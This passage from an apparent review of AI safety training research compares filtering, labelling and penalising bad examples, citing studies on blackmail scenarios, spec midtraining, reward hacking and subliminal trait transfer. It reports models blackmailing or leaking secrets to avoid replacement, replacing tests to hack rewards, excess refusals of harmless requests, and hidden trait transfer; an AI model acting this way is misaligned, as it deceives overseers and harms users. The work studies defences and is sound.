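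*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) came closer to repeating Anthropic's method. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 pieces of advice and fiction based on Claude's constitution, and a second collection of similar size based on a handbook about careful work, with nothing about ethical values. The researchers trained small add-ons on each collection for four families of open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. In their main model, the constitution add-on almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in tests like Anthropic's, while the handbook add-on made the model easier to trick into helping with harmful requests. This suggests that the ethical content caused much of the difference, since the same model had written both collections in the same way.

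However, a stronger version, which subtracted the effects of the handbook add-on from those of the constitution add-on, refused harmless requests 10 to 18 percentage points more often than the original model. Results in the other families were generally similar but smaller and less consistent. Lowet was also working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

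### When the examples run out

Kutasov and colleagues think that blackmail came from gaps in the safety training, which let the model fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, the earlier stage of training on general text. That text includes science fiction about AI systems that turn against people. At the time of Claude 4, most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. It contained little to guide an agent that had an email account and was threatened with deletion, so the model may have continued the scenario as if it were a dramatic story.

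Several results fit this account. In variants of a sabotage scenario, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Misbehaviour also fell after the researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems acting well, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Further training on rewards reduced misbehaviour too, which counts against the rival explanation that the rewards had encouraged it. The stories' success doesn't prove the account, though, because such stories might improve a model's conduct whatever had caused the misbehaviour.

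The researchers then extended this approach with many articles, blog posts and other documents about the constitution, and more stories. This is a form of character training, in which a model is trained on documents, examples and sometimes rewards that express a written description of how it should behave. The training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the researchers report that the benefit lasted through later training on rewards. These figures cover only blackmail, so they are not comparable with the earlier averages.

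Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from question-and-answer chats with the same information, and models that learned them better also tended to blackmail less. But the models still answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

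Their account also helps explain why training on test-like scenarios carried over so poorly. In their experiments, this training reduced misbehaviour in the tests but did not improve results on the wider assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

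Good conduct can carry over between kinds of harm when the situations are more alike. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but had received no safety training. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good responses to harmful requests, which all concerned harassment in some versions and illegal acts in others. This narrow training still made the model significantly safer on a general test and on a category of harm that the researchers had removed from its training examples.

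The size of the improvement depended on the ethical theory behind the responses. Del Pinal and colleagues compared consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, with duty ethics, virtue ethics, and a set of principles for an AI that is subordinate to people. The theory that did best after broad safety training didn't always carry over best from narrow training. All these tests used chat requests, so they don't show that the same training would prevent blackmail by an agent with tools.

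### One set of examples, two lessons

Drives past working traffic lights couldn't show a learner which of two rulebooks to follow when the lights had failed, but a written explanation could. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. After pretraining, their method trains a model first on artificial articles and other texts about its spec, then on examples of good conduct.

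Their simplest experiment used chats about cheese, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the chats.

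For a more serious test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The good examples were short conversations without tools. In the test, the model managed a company's email and discovered that it might be replaced. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking the company's secrets or putting an employee in danger.

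The combination of documents and examples reduced harmful conduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone came close, and examples alone left the rates at 48% and 14% even when they included written reasoning. This qualifies the result from *Teaching Claude Why*, since reasoning in the examples wasn't always enough. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them.

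Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the spec. The first stated five rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more detailed rules, at about the same length as the second. Both additions improved conduct. With only the five rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Adding detailed rules cut this to 12%, and adding reasons cut it to 2%.

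Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust such training is, using larger models and an invented job in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews. The dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew that has had the fewest that year. The researchers trained the GLM-4.5-Air model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In new cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, so the basic effect that Li and colleagues found held up.

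The model's adherence to the charter proved easy to undo. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant picked the cheapest crew contrary to the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. This is understandable because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so every example that could distinguish the motives favoured profit. But when the researchers included equal numbers of examples for each side, 10% apiece, both motives learned from documents still weakened.

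The two charter-trained models were hard to tell apart in conversation. The one that now mostly chose profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the other, so asking it about its norms would not have revealed the change.

The researchers also tested whether the documents could teach charter rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. The examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents containing worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. This suggests that documents would be less effective at teaching conduct that nobody can demonstrate.

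Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have more effective methods. They also studied the fair allocation of work rather than serious harm. De la Fuente and Conmy, however, found a related weakness in the models that Li and colleagues had released. They further trained two of these models on harmless examples that had nothing to do with self-preservation. In a single run of each, the model trained only on good examples lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the one that had also trained on the documents lost up to 39%.

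### Anthropic testing Claude

Anthropic developed the method in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained the models, wrote the scenarios and reported the results. Its researchers acknowledged many weaknesses, including that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. But the main experiments tested behavior in only three scenarios, mostly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and no outside group has the means to repeat them exactly.

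Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence of good conduct in other situations, because it was one of the two released models that had trained on similar scenarios. Later models' pretraining text may have included descriptions of the test. A model with a perfect score could also still resort to blackmail occasionally. If it never did so in 500 runs, for instance, its true rate could still be about 0.6%.

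Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports harmful or unauthorised conduct in new scenarios by recent models from several companies, including Claude models. The researchers set out to find failures and ran most scenarios only 20 times per model, so their figures don't show how often such conduct occurs in ordinary use.

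## Is it better to remove bad examples or to show them marked as bad?

A trainer who finds bad examples can delete them or use them in training. The company can remove the 100 drives that run the red light, as most of the filters so far have done. It can instead keep them, labelled "bad", with the other 900 labelled "good". If the learner reads text, the company can write a warning that describes what those drivers did. Or it can penalise the drives, so that training makes similar driving less likely. Removing the drives leaves the learner with no information about what those drivers did. The other methods use that information, but some risk teaching the learner to run red lights too.

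### A label has the same target as a filter

Suppose the learner reads each drive's label before the drive itself. After the label "good", a perfect imitator produces only good drives, in their original proportions, so a car that always starts from that label drives exactly as if the company had deleted the bad drives. If the checkers miss 20 of the 100 offences, 20 of the 920 drives they pass as good run a red light, and the car will run about 2% of red lights whether the company removed the other 80 drives or labelled them "bad".

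Real learners imitate imperfectly, so training a car on drives labelled "bad" can still improve its steering, or its ability to recognise when someone is about to run a red light. But the trained car can also drive badly on request, running every red light when it is given the label "bad".

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of these treatments. The researchers trained very small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens each and studied three kinds of unwanted text: offensive language, personal details such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. A program scored every sentence or line. One model trained on everything, another only on documents that scored well, and a third on everything, with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line. The researchers gave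 the third model the "good" marker as a prompt when generating text.

A classifier gave the ordinary model's text an average toxicity probability of 1.41%, and the labelled model's text 0.11%. Filtering ranked first or second at avoiding unwanted text on all three tasks. But on two of them it reduced general ability more than any other method, judging by how far the model's predictions differed from those of a much larger model. The comparison slightly favours labels because the filter removed whole documents, so a few offensive sentences could deprive the filtered model of a page of harmless text that the labelled model kept.

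They trained another model with a penalty. For each token x in a bad sentence, training maximised log(1 − π(x)), which rises as the model becomes less likely to write that token. This worked well against offensive language but barely reduced personal details or badly styled code. The model penalised for offensive language also became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. Most words in an offensive sentence are ordinary, and the penalty applies to them too.

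### What a model loses if it never reads about harm

A chatbot has to handle harmful requests whether or not it has read about harmful things. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing harmful text helps it do so. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They then gave every model the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and afterwards all the models almost always refused such requests. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

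They succeeded 38.8% of the time with the model trained on everything, and 43.8% of the time with the model trained on only the safest pages. Maini and colleagues think the second model never learned how to respond to harmful material because it wasn't trained on any. Their explanation is plausible, but that model also lost a lot of ordinary knowledge, and a difference of five points is not large.

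The researchers then put the harmful material back in other forms, one after another. Another language model rewrote the mildly harmful pages in an educational style that explained what was wrong, which lowered the success rate to 33.6%. Turning the worst pages into conversations where an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why lowered it to 25.1%, and essays on the ethics of the same subjects lowered it to 20.0%. These additions show the learner good conduct in response to bad material more than they show bad conduct marked as bad.

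Labels helped as well. Maini and colleagues scattered a tag through harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can discard the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time with tags in pretraining, compared with about 30% when tags were introduced only during fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues had also found that labels worked better when used throughout pretraining than when introduced at a later stage.

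In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added bad text without labels. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step.

As expected, the models wrote more toxic text the more 4chan data they were trained on. But they also got better at detecting toxic text, and the researchers could use this to make them less toxic with a method called steering. A language model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations. Researchers find the direction that separates toxic from harmless text, then push the activations away from toxic text while the model writes.

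Steering works badly when directions overlap. If v₁ is the direction for toxicity and v₂, v₃ and so on are the directions for other concepts, all of length one, Li and colleagues define the entanglement of toxicity as

E = max |v₁ · vⱼ|

where the maximum runs over the other concepts. At an entanglement of 0.8, pushing one unit away from toxicity also moves the model 0.8 units along the direction of some unrelated concept, which can spoil its writing. Some overlap is unavoidable because a model has more concepts than dimensions. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it.

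The results from the billion-parameter models were consistent with this. With steering, toxicity first fell as the share of 4chan posts in the training data grew, then rose again when the share became too large. For the same reduction in toxicity, the steered models also kept more of their general ability than models treated with several standard methods. So some bad text can be useful to a developer who is certain to correct the model afterwards. But anyone who obtains the model and switches the steering off has a more toxic model than one trained on clean text. The experiment also covered only abusive language, which is very different from an agent blackmailing somebody.

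### When the bad examples are about AI systems

Anthropic's researchers suspected that stories about hostile AI systems had contributed to their models' blackmail. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text from which a keyword filter had removed about 9%, including most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's, and the documents explained why the AI avoided the alternative.

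The researchers then told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Extra documents about bad AI systems raised the rate to 51%, and documents about good ones cut it to 9%. On another set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order.

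A model that ignored the question would score 50%, since the researchers presented the two answers in both orders. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean only that the model was closer to guessing, and the second set of questions showed no such rise. The fall to 9% is much more convincing. It also didn't require filtering, since adding the good documents worked about as well without the filter as with it. The extra documents lowered average performance on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

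After the same further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the model trained on the good documents did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI systems now did better than the ordinary one. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that bad text can make a model easier to correct. But Tice and colleagues found that other ways of adding such stories did lasting harm, so this result doesn't justify adding them freely.

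Removing bad text helped in this experiment and slightly hurt in the one by Maini and colleagues, probably because the model learns different things from the two kinds of text. A story about a scheming AI is close to a demonstration, since it shows a character like the one the model will play, while a web page about fraud mainly gives the model information about something users may ask for. In both experiments, adding good conduct helped more than removing bad text.

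### Discarding the weaker players

Removing bad examples can also leave too little to learn from. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained programs to imitate human players of StarCraft II, a strategy game with roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Their full collection held about 2.8 million recordings, each from one player's side of a game, and all the players ranked in the top 22%.

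An agent trained to imitate the full collection of recordings beat a strong built-in opponent 84% of the time. Training on only the 65,000 recordings by the best players lowered the win rate to 65%. Keeping only the games those players won halved that set and lowered the win rate to 51%. The best result, 89%, came from training on everything, then fine-tuning on about 22,000 wins by top players.

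Mathieu and colleagues explain why coverage matters, meaning how many of the possible combinations of situation and action appear in the recordings. Like the clean drives, top players' games rarely show how to recover from a clumsy imitator's mistakes. Quantity matters too. A random tenth of the full collection worked almost as well as all of it, but smaller collections did noticeably worse, and the top players' games make up only about 2%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of coverage and quantity, and the researchers trained only one model for each selection.

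The program that learned from everything also received each player's skill rating as an input during training. During play, the researchers set this rating to the maximum. The program could therefore learn how the game works from weaker players' games without copying their level of play.

### When the learner copies the warning too

Programming guides often print insecure code under a warning not to use it. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested what a language model learns from such material. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on clean code mixed with different kinds of material about security flaws, then asked it for code prone to these flaws, such as database queries.

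Before any fine-tuning, 16.7% of the model's answers contained insecure code. This rose to 83.3% after training on insecure code presented as normal, and to 76.7% after training on the same kind of code with explicit warnings. The figure was 33.3% after training on prose descriptions of the flaws with no code, and 10% after training on additional clean code.

Every rate here matches a whole number out of 30, so each probably comes from about 30 answers. With so few answers, the test could miss a 25-point reduction in insecure code from the warnings, and the apparent benefit of clean code is a difference of two answers. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is too large to be chance. But this is one author's work on small models and one kind of task, so it needs repeating before anyone concludes that warnings never work.

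The model trained on warnings included the warning in every answer. It had learned to write insecure code with a note saying not to use it, as its examples did. Korbak and colleagues could choose which kind of text their model would produce by starting it with the "good" marker, but a warning in the training data doesn't allow that choice when the model is in use.

One of Enkhbayar's own results suggests that the model could still avoid writing insecure code. Instructions to write secure code had no effect, but telling the model that its training might be compromised cut the rate of insecure code to zero. Enkhbayar considers this impractical, because whoever writes the instruction must already know about the problem.

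Documents can also discuss bad conduct without demonstrating it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary work at Anthropic on such documents. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward in a way its designers did not intend. The researchers wrote two large sets of artificial documents, one describing Claude as often reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations, and both mentioned reward hacking about equally often.

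In the largest model tested, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In a smaller model, Claude Haiku, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. In two other models, one of the sets did not have the expected effect. Since both sets mentioned the subject equally often, the models must have learned from the claims in the documents. But those claims were about how Claude behaves, which is different from a warning about what it should avoid.

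Training on the favourable documents had the unwanted side effect of making the largest model reason more often about how to maximise its reward, from 0.5% of cases to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents presented following the user's wishes as the best way to maximise reward. More realistic training afterwards removed most of the worst effects of the unfavourable documents and substantially weakened the others.

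### Screening out cheats or penalising them

In reinforcement learning, the learner keeps producing new bad examples. The trainer can either screen them out of training or keep them and penalize them with a low reward. Researchers compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as it learned to solve 992 programming problems.

The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for correct formatting, and training made answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. The researchers deliberately left a loophole. The tests ran inside a function called `run_tests`, and the model could replace them by defining its own function with that name in its answer. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the loophole.

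Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of answers. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. By the end, about 79% of its answers to new problems were hacks, meaning they failed the real tests but passed the model's own. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

The researchers then added a monitor that flagged hacks. Screening excluded flagged answers from the training update, while the penalty left them only the half point for formatting. Because the researchers could run the real tests, they could use a perfect monitor. With it, hacking fell to 0.9% under screening and about 0% under the penalty, and the models learned to program at least as well as one trained without the loophole.

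It may seem odd that hacking survived at all when no hack ever contributed to training. Correct answers that also replaced the tests did contribute, though, because they were not hacks by the researchers' definition. To see the effect, suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the tests. (The figure is made up.) An answer that leaves the tests alone scores 3.5 points if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, so it averages

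0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1

Screening removes the hacks, which are the wrong answers among those that replace the tests. The remaining answers that replace the tests are all right and score 3.5, so training makes replacing the tests more common, including on problems that the model can't solve. The penalty instead keeps the wrong answers in training with a score of half a point each. Answers that replace the tests then average 1.1, the same as answers that don't, so replacing the tests gives no advantage.

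This is the same distortion as in the recordings of people who ran the red light and got home safely. The earlier result that ignoring failures has the same average effect as penalising them doesn't apply here, because screening removes failures from only one of the two groups. The researchers saw attempts to replace the tests increase under screening. They give a more general explanation, which is that screening removes the hacks but leaves related behaviour that can continue to make them more likely.

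### The cost of a false accusation

Few trainers have a perfect monitor, so the researchers also tried three imperfect kinds: the perfect monitor with random errors added, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and another language model used as a judge. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with screening and in only one with a penalty.

The judge was right only about half the time during training, although it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalizing the answers it flagged still prevented hacking, but removing them failed in two of the three runs. Screening with a monitor that flags most answers leaves little for the model to learn from, so the few hacks it misses have a large influence.

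However, inaccurate penalties harmed the model's programming more than inaccurate screening did. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems. When the monitor wrongly flags a good answer, screening discards it, but the penalty trains the model to avoid it. The score applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which part of the code the penalty was for.

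A penalty can also be too small. In the one penalty run that failed, the monitor missed a tenth of the hacks, so a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so when the model couldn't solve a problem, it still scored higher on average by hacking. The researchers calculate that taking away 4 points instead of 3 would have lowered the average for a hack to −0.1, but would also have made every false alarm more harmful.

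They also tried a kind of label, in which the training instructions described the hack as acceptable and the test instructions did not. In some runs the model then hacked little at test time, and in others it hacked almost as much as with no treatment. All these results come from one small model and one loophole, mostly with three runs per condition.

### Learning what to penalise from bad examples

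A penalty doesn't always need a monitor or a simulator. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses two sets of recordings. The larger set shows skilled conduct, some of it safe and some unsafe. The smaller set shows skilled but unsafe conduct, and the paper's example is drives that run red lights. The dangerous moments in those drives are not labelled.

The method first learns a cost for each action in each situation. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the sign reversed, so that a drive from the unsafe set should have a higher total cost than one from the mixed set. Ordinary steering is common in both sets and so earns little cost, while running red lights is more common in the unsafe set and earns a lot. The learner then minimises

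−E[log π(a | s)] + α E[Q(s, a)]

The first term trains the learner to imitate the mixed set. Q(s, a) is the total cost the learner can expect after action a in situation s, and α sets how heavily that cost counts. The learner therefore copies skilled driving except where it resembles the unsafe examples.

On six simulated tasks, such as moving a robot quickly under a speed limit, the method was generally safer than imitation alone and three other methods that used the same unsafe examples, with little loss of skill. But as Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of unsafe recordings from 50 to five in one task, safety got steadily worse. With fewer recordings, more kinds of unsafe conduct were missing, and the learner can't work out a penalty for conduct it has never seen. It would learn nothing about passing cyclists too closely from a hundred recordings of drivers running red lights.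 Waymo's researchers had covered more cases by creating their own examples of driving mistakes. The method also needs many skilled recordings, which Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Choosing a treatment

Removing bad examples makes most sense when they show someone in the learner's own role, such as an AI assistant that blackmails somebody, and plenty of good examples remain. Removal is also safer than labeling if outsiders can choose the label or switch it off. However, it can't stop the learner from picking up bad traits from examples that look harmless. Developers should replace the examples they remove with ones that show good conduct in the same situations.

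Labeling bad examples is better than removing them when good examples are scarce or the bad ones contain a lot of useful skill, as with the weaker StarCraft players. The developer must be able to set the label to "good" when the system is in use. If that isn't possible, training on everything and then fine-tuning on the best examples gives some of the same benefit.

A model that must recognise harmful requests needs training text about harm. On current evidence, the safest text is an explanation or a refusal that doesn't reproduce the harmful content. Putting a warning above working insecure code is a poor choice because the model can still learn to copy the code.

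Penalties suit a learner that chooses its own actions and can find new ways to misbehave, provided the monitor rarely flags good conduct. If false alarms are common, screening out flagged examples preserves more skill. The trainer should then also count near misses, such as correct answers that replace the tests, because these can increase even while the monitor detects no hacks.

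## What can pass through a filter that removes every bad act?

Screening during reinforcement learning let through answers that were correct but also replaced the tests, because the researchers had not defined them as hacks. Even a filter with the right definition and no errors can pass on a bad habit, because an example contains more than the act the filter judges. A written answer may include the reasoning behind it, and its wording carries faint traces of the model that wrote it. Most real filters also miss some bad acts.

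### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

In 2025 a small team tried to train a model to reward hack using examples that contained no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but the expected answer in the faulty test was 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by including a special case for the faulty one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

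The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that took special cases, or it would not be rewarded. Under these instructions, it hacked in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, used another language model to catch any remaining hacks, and then checked examples by hand. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning followed by an honest program.

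They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, both with and without the original instructions. The model hacked less after training with the instructions, but after training without them it hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind.

The reasoning in the examples may explain this. The model mentions the test cases in half of the traces, states an intention to pass them in 32%, and points out that one of them is wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considers adding a condition to get around the faulty test, then writes the correct program anyway. The researchers picked ten traces at random and judged two to be that suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

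A perfect imitator of these examples would never hack, since every trace ends in an honest program. The model must have learned the reasoning more readily than the honest ending. The following example shows how this could raise hacking, using made-up figures except for the 32%. Suppose that before training, the model thinks about passing the tests in 5% of its answers and hacks in half of those, so it hacks in 2.5% of all answers. After training, it thinks about the tests in 32% of its answers, the same rate as in the examples, and hacks in 30% of those, or 9.6% of all answers. Hacking rises because these thoughts are much more common, even though each one leads to a hack less often.

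On this account, the effect should depend on how often a model hacks before training. A model that already reasons about the tests in 60% of its answers, and hacks in half of those, would fall from 30% to the same 9.6%. When the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples without the instructions, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, leaving the instructions out led to more hacking than keeping them in.

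When the team published the results online, one objection from readers was that the language model used as a judge might have missed some hacks. It had missed two or three, which the researchers found and removed by hand. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader suspected that the filter favoured problems where hacking is awkward, so the examples taught the model to talk about hacking wherever it couldn't easily do it. The researchers replied that with ten attempts per problem they could often find an honest answer even where hacks were common. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the filter would still exclude any problem where all ten attempts were hacks.

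A third objection concerned the team's most eye-catching comparison, that training on honest examples without the instructions produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with them. The reader pointed out that a model trained on hacks with the instructions learns to hack when told to, so it's a weak standard of comparison. This seems right, since training on hacks without the instructions produced more hacking than either.

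Others noted that engineers already use this technique deliberately, training a model on answers it wrote under a special prompt so that it later behaves as if the prompt were still there. One reader wondered whether this would also work for good conduct, and Kutasov and colleagues have since used it to improve a model's behavior.

The most useful missing experiment is to train on the programs without the reasoning. The researchers agreed it would be valuable. They also think their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. In addition, 146 examples of one kind of task are too few to support general conclusions with much confidence.

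### Traits in lists of numbers

If the reasoning passes on the habit, a stricter filter could remove suspicious reasoning too. But Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass between models through text that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program deletes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researcher then trains a student model to reproduce the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats. Sometimes the trained student names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect consistently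 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less reliably in open models.

Misalignment can pass between models in this way too, according to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They also describe a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, which says that one small enough training step on a teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the output is about. A simplified version shows why. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the direction to the teacher is

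δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

so the step never leads away from the teacher. The argument needs the two models to start from the same parameters, because otherwise δ isn't small and a single J can't describe both. It also doesn't say how far the student moves, or whether anyone would notice the trait. And a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction has exactly the student's parameters, so the theorem applies to it only as far as the instruction acts like a small change in parameters.

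### An artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W₀ and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has only r columns and A has only r rows, where r is called the rank. The number α controls the size of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

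The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves. Afterwards the figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student matches the teacher's numbers by taking on the preference that shaped them, instead of just learning which numbers are common.

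The effect also depended heavily on a standard line at the start of each training example, which told the model that it was Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. When the test omitted that line, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. When the researchers switched on the LoRA corrections only at the word "Qwen", they recovered most of the effect for the animals they tested.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism, based on steering a model's activations, for how a list of numbers can carry a preference for an animal. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's average activations, and how training shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the student's shift after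 training removed more than half of the new preference.

On this account, a push in the cat direction changes what a model writes about animals and slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. The filter removes the writing about animals but leaves the altered choice of numbers. The student can match those numbers by learning the same push, which then affects its answers about animals too. This would explain why the trait rarely passes between different models, since the same push would alter their numbers differently. It also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither pushing the untrained model in the animal's direction nor training it on number lists ever made it name the animal.

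The two accounts are mostly compatible. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning when they fully fine-tuned three open models, and the copying of the direction was weaker. But they found an effect in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues found none. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction doesn't account for the whole effect. Neither paper can explain Cloud and colleagues' strongest results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even if the effect is an artefact of LoRA, that is only mildly reassuring, since many developers use LoRA.

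### Looking for a trait nobody has named

A developer who tests a student only for the traits its teacher is known to have might miss other changes. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

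Across five open models and several kinds of output, including solutions to mathematics problems and Python code, the teacher's own trait gained the most in 222 of 900 cases. With 30 traits compared, chance would produce about 30 such cases. Another trait gained more in the other 678, so the transfer is quite specific but often favours a closely related trait. All the students shared a base model with their teachers.

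Egan and colleagues tried to find a trait without knowing what to look for. Their method needs several sets of examples on different tasks, all from the same teacher. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each set and record how its parameters change. The skills a model needs differ between tasks, while an unrelated trait should change the parameters in much the same way each time. When directions are independent, the method scores each one by dividing the average change along it by the variance of that change across tasks. Suppose three sets of examples move the parameters by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, but the trait scores 150 and the skill about 0.56.

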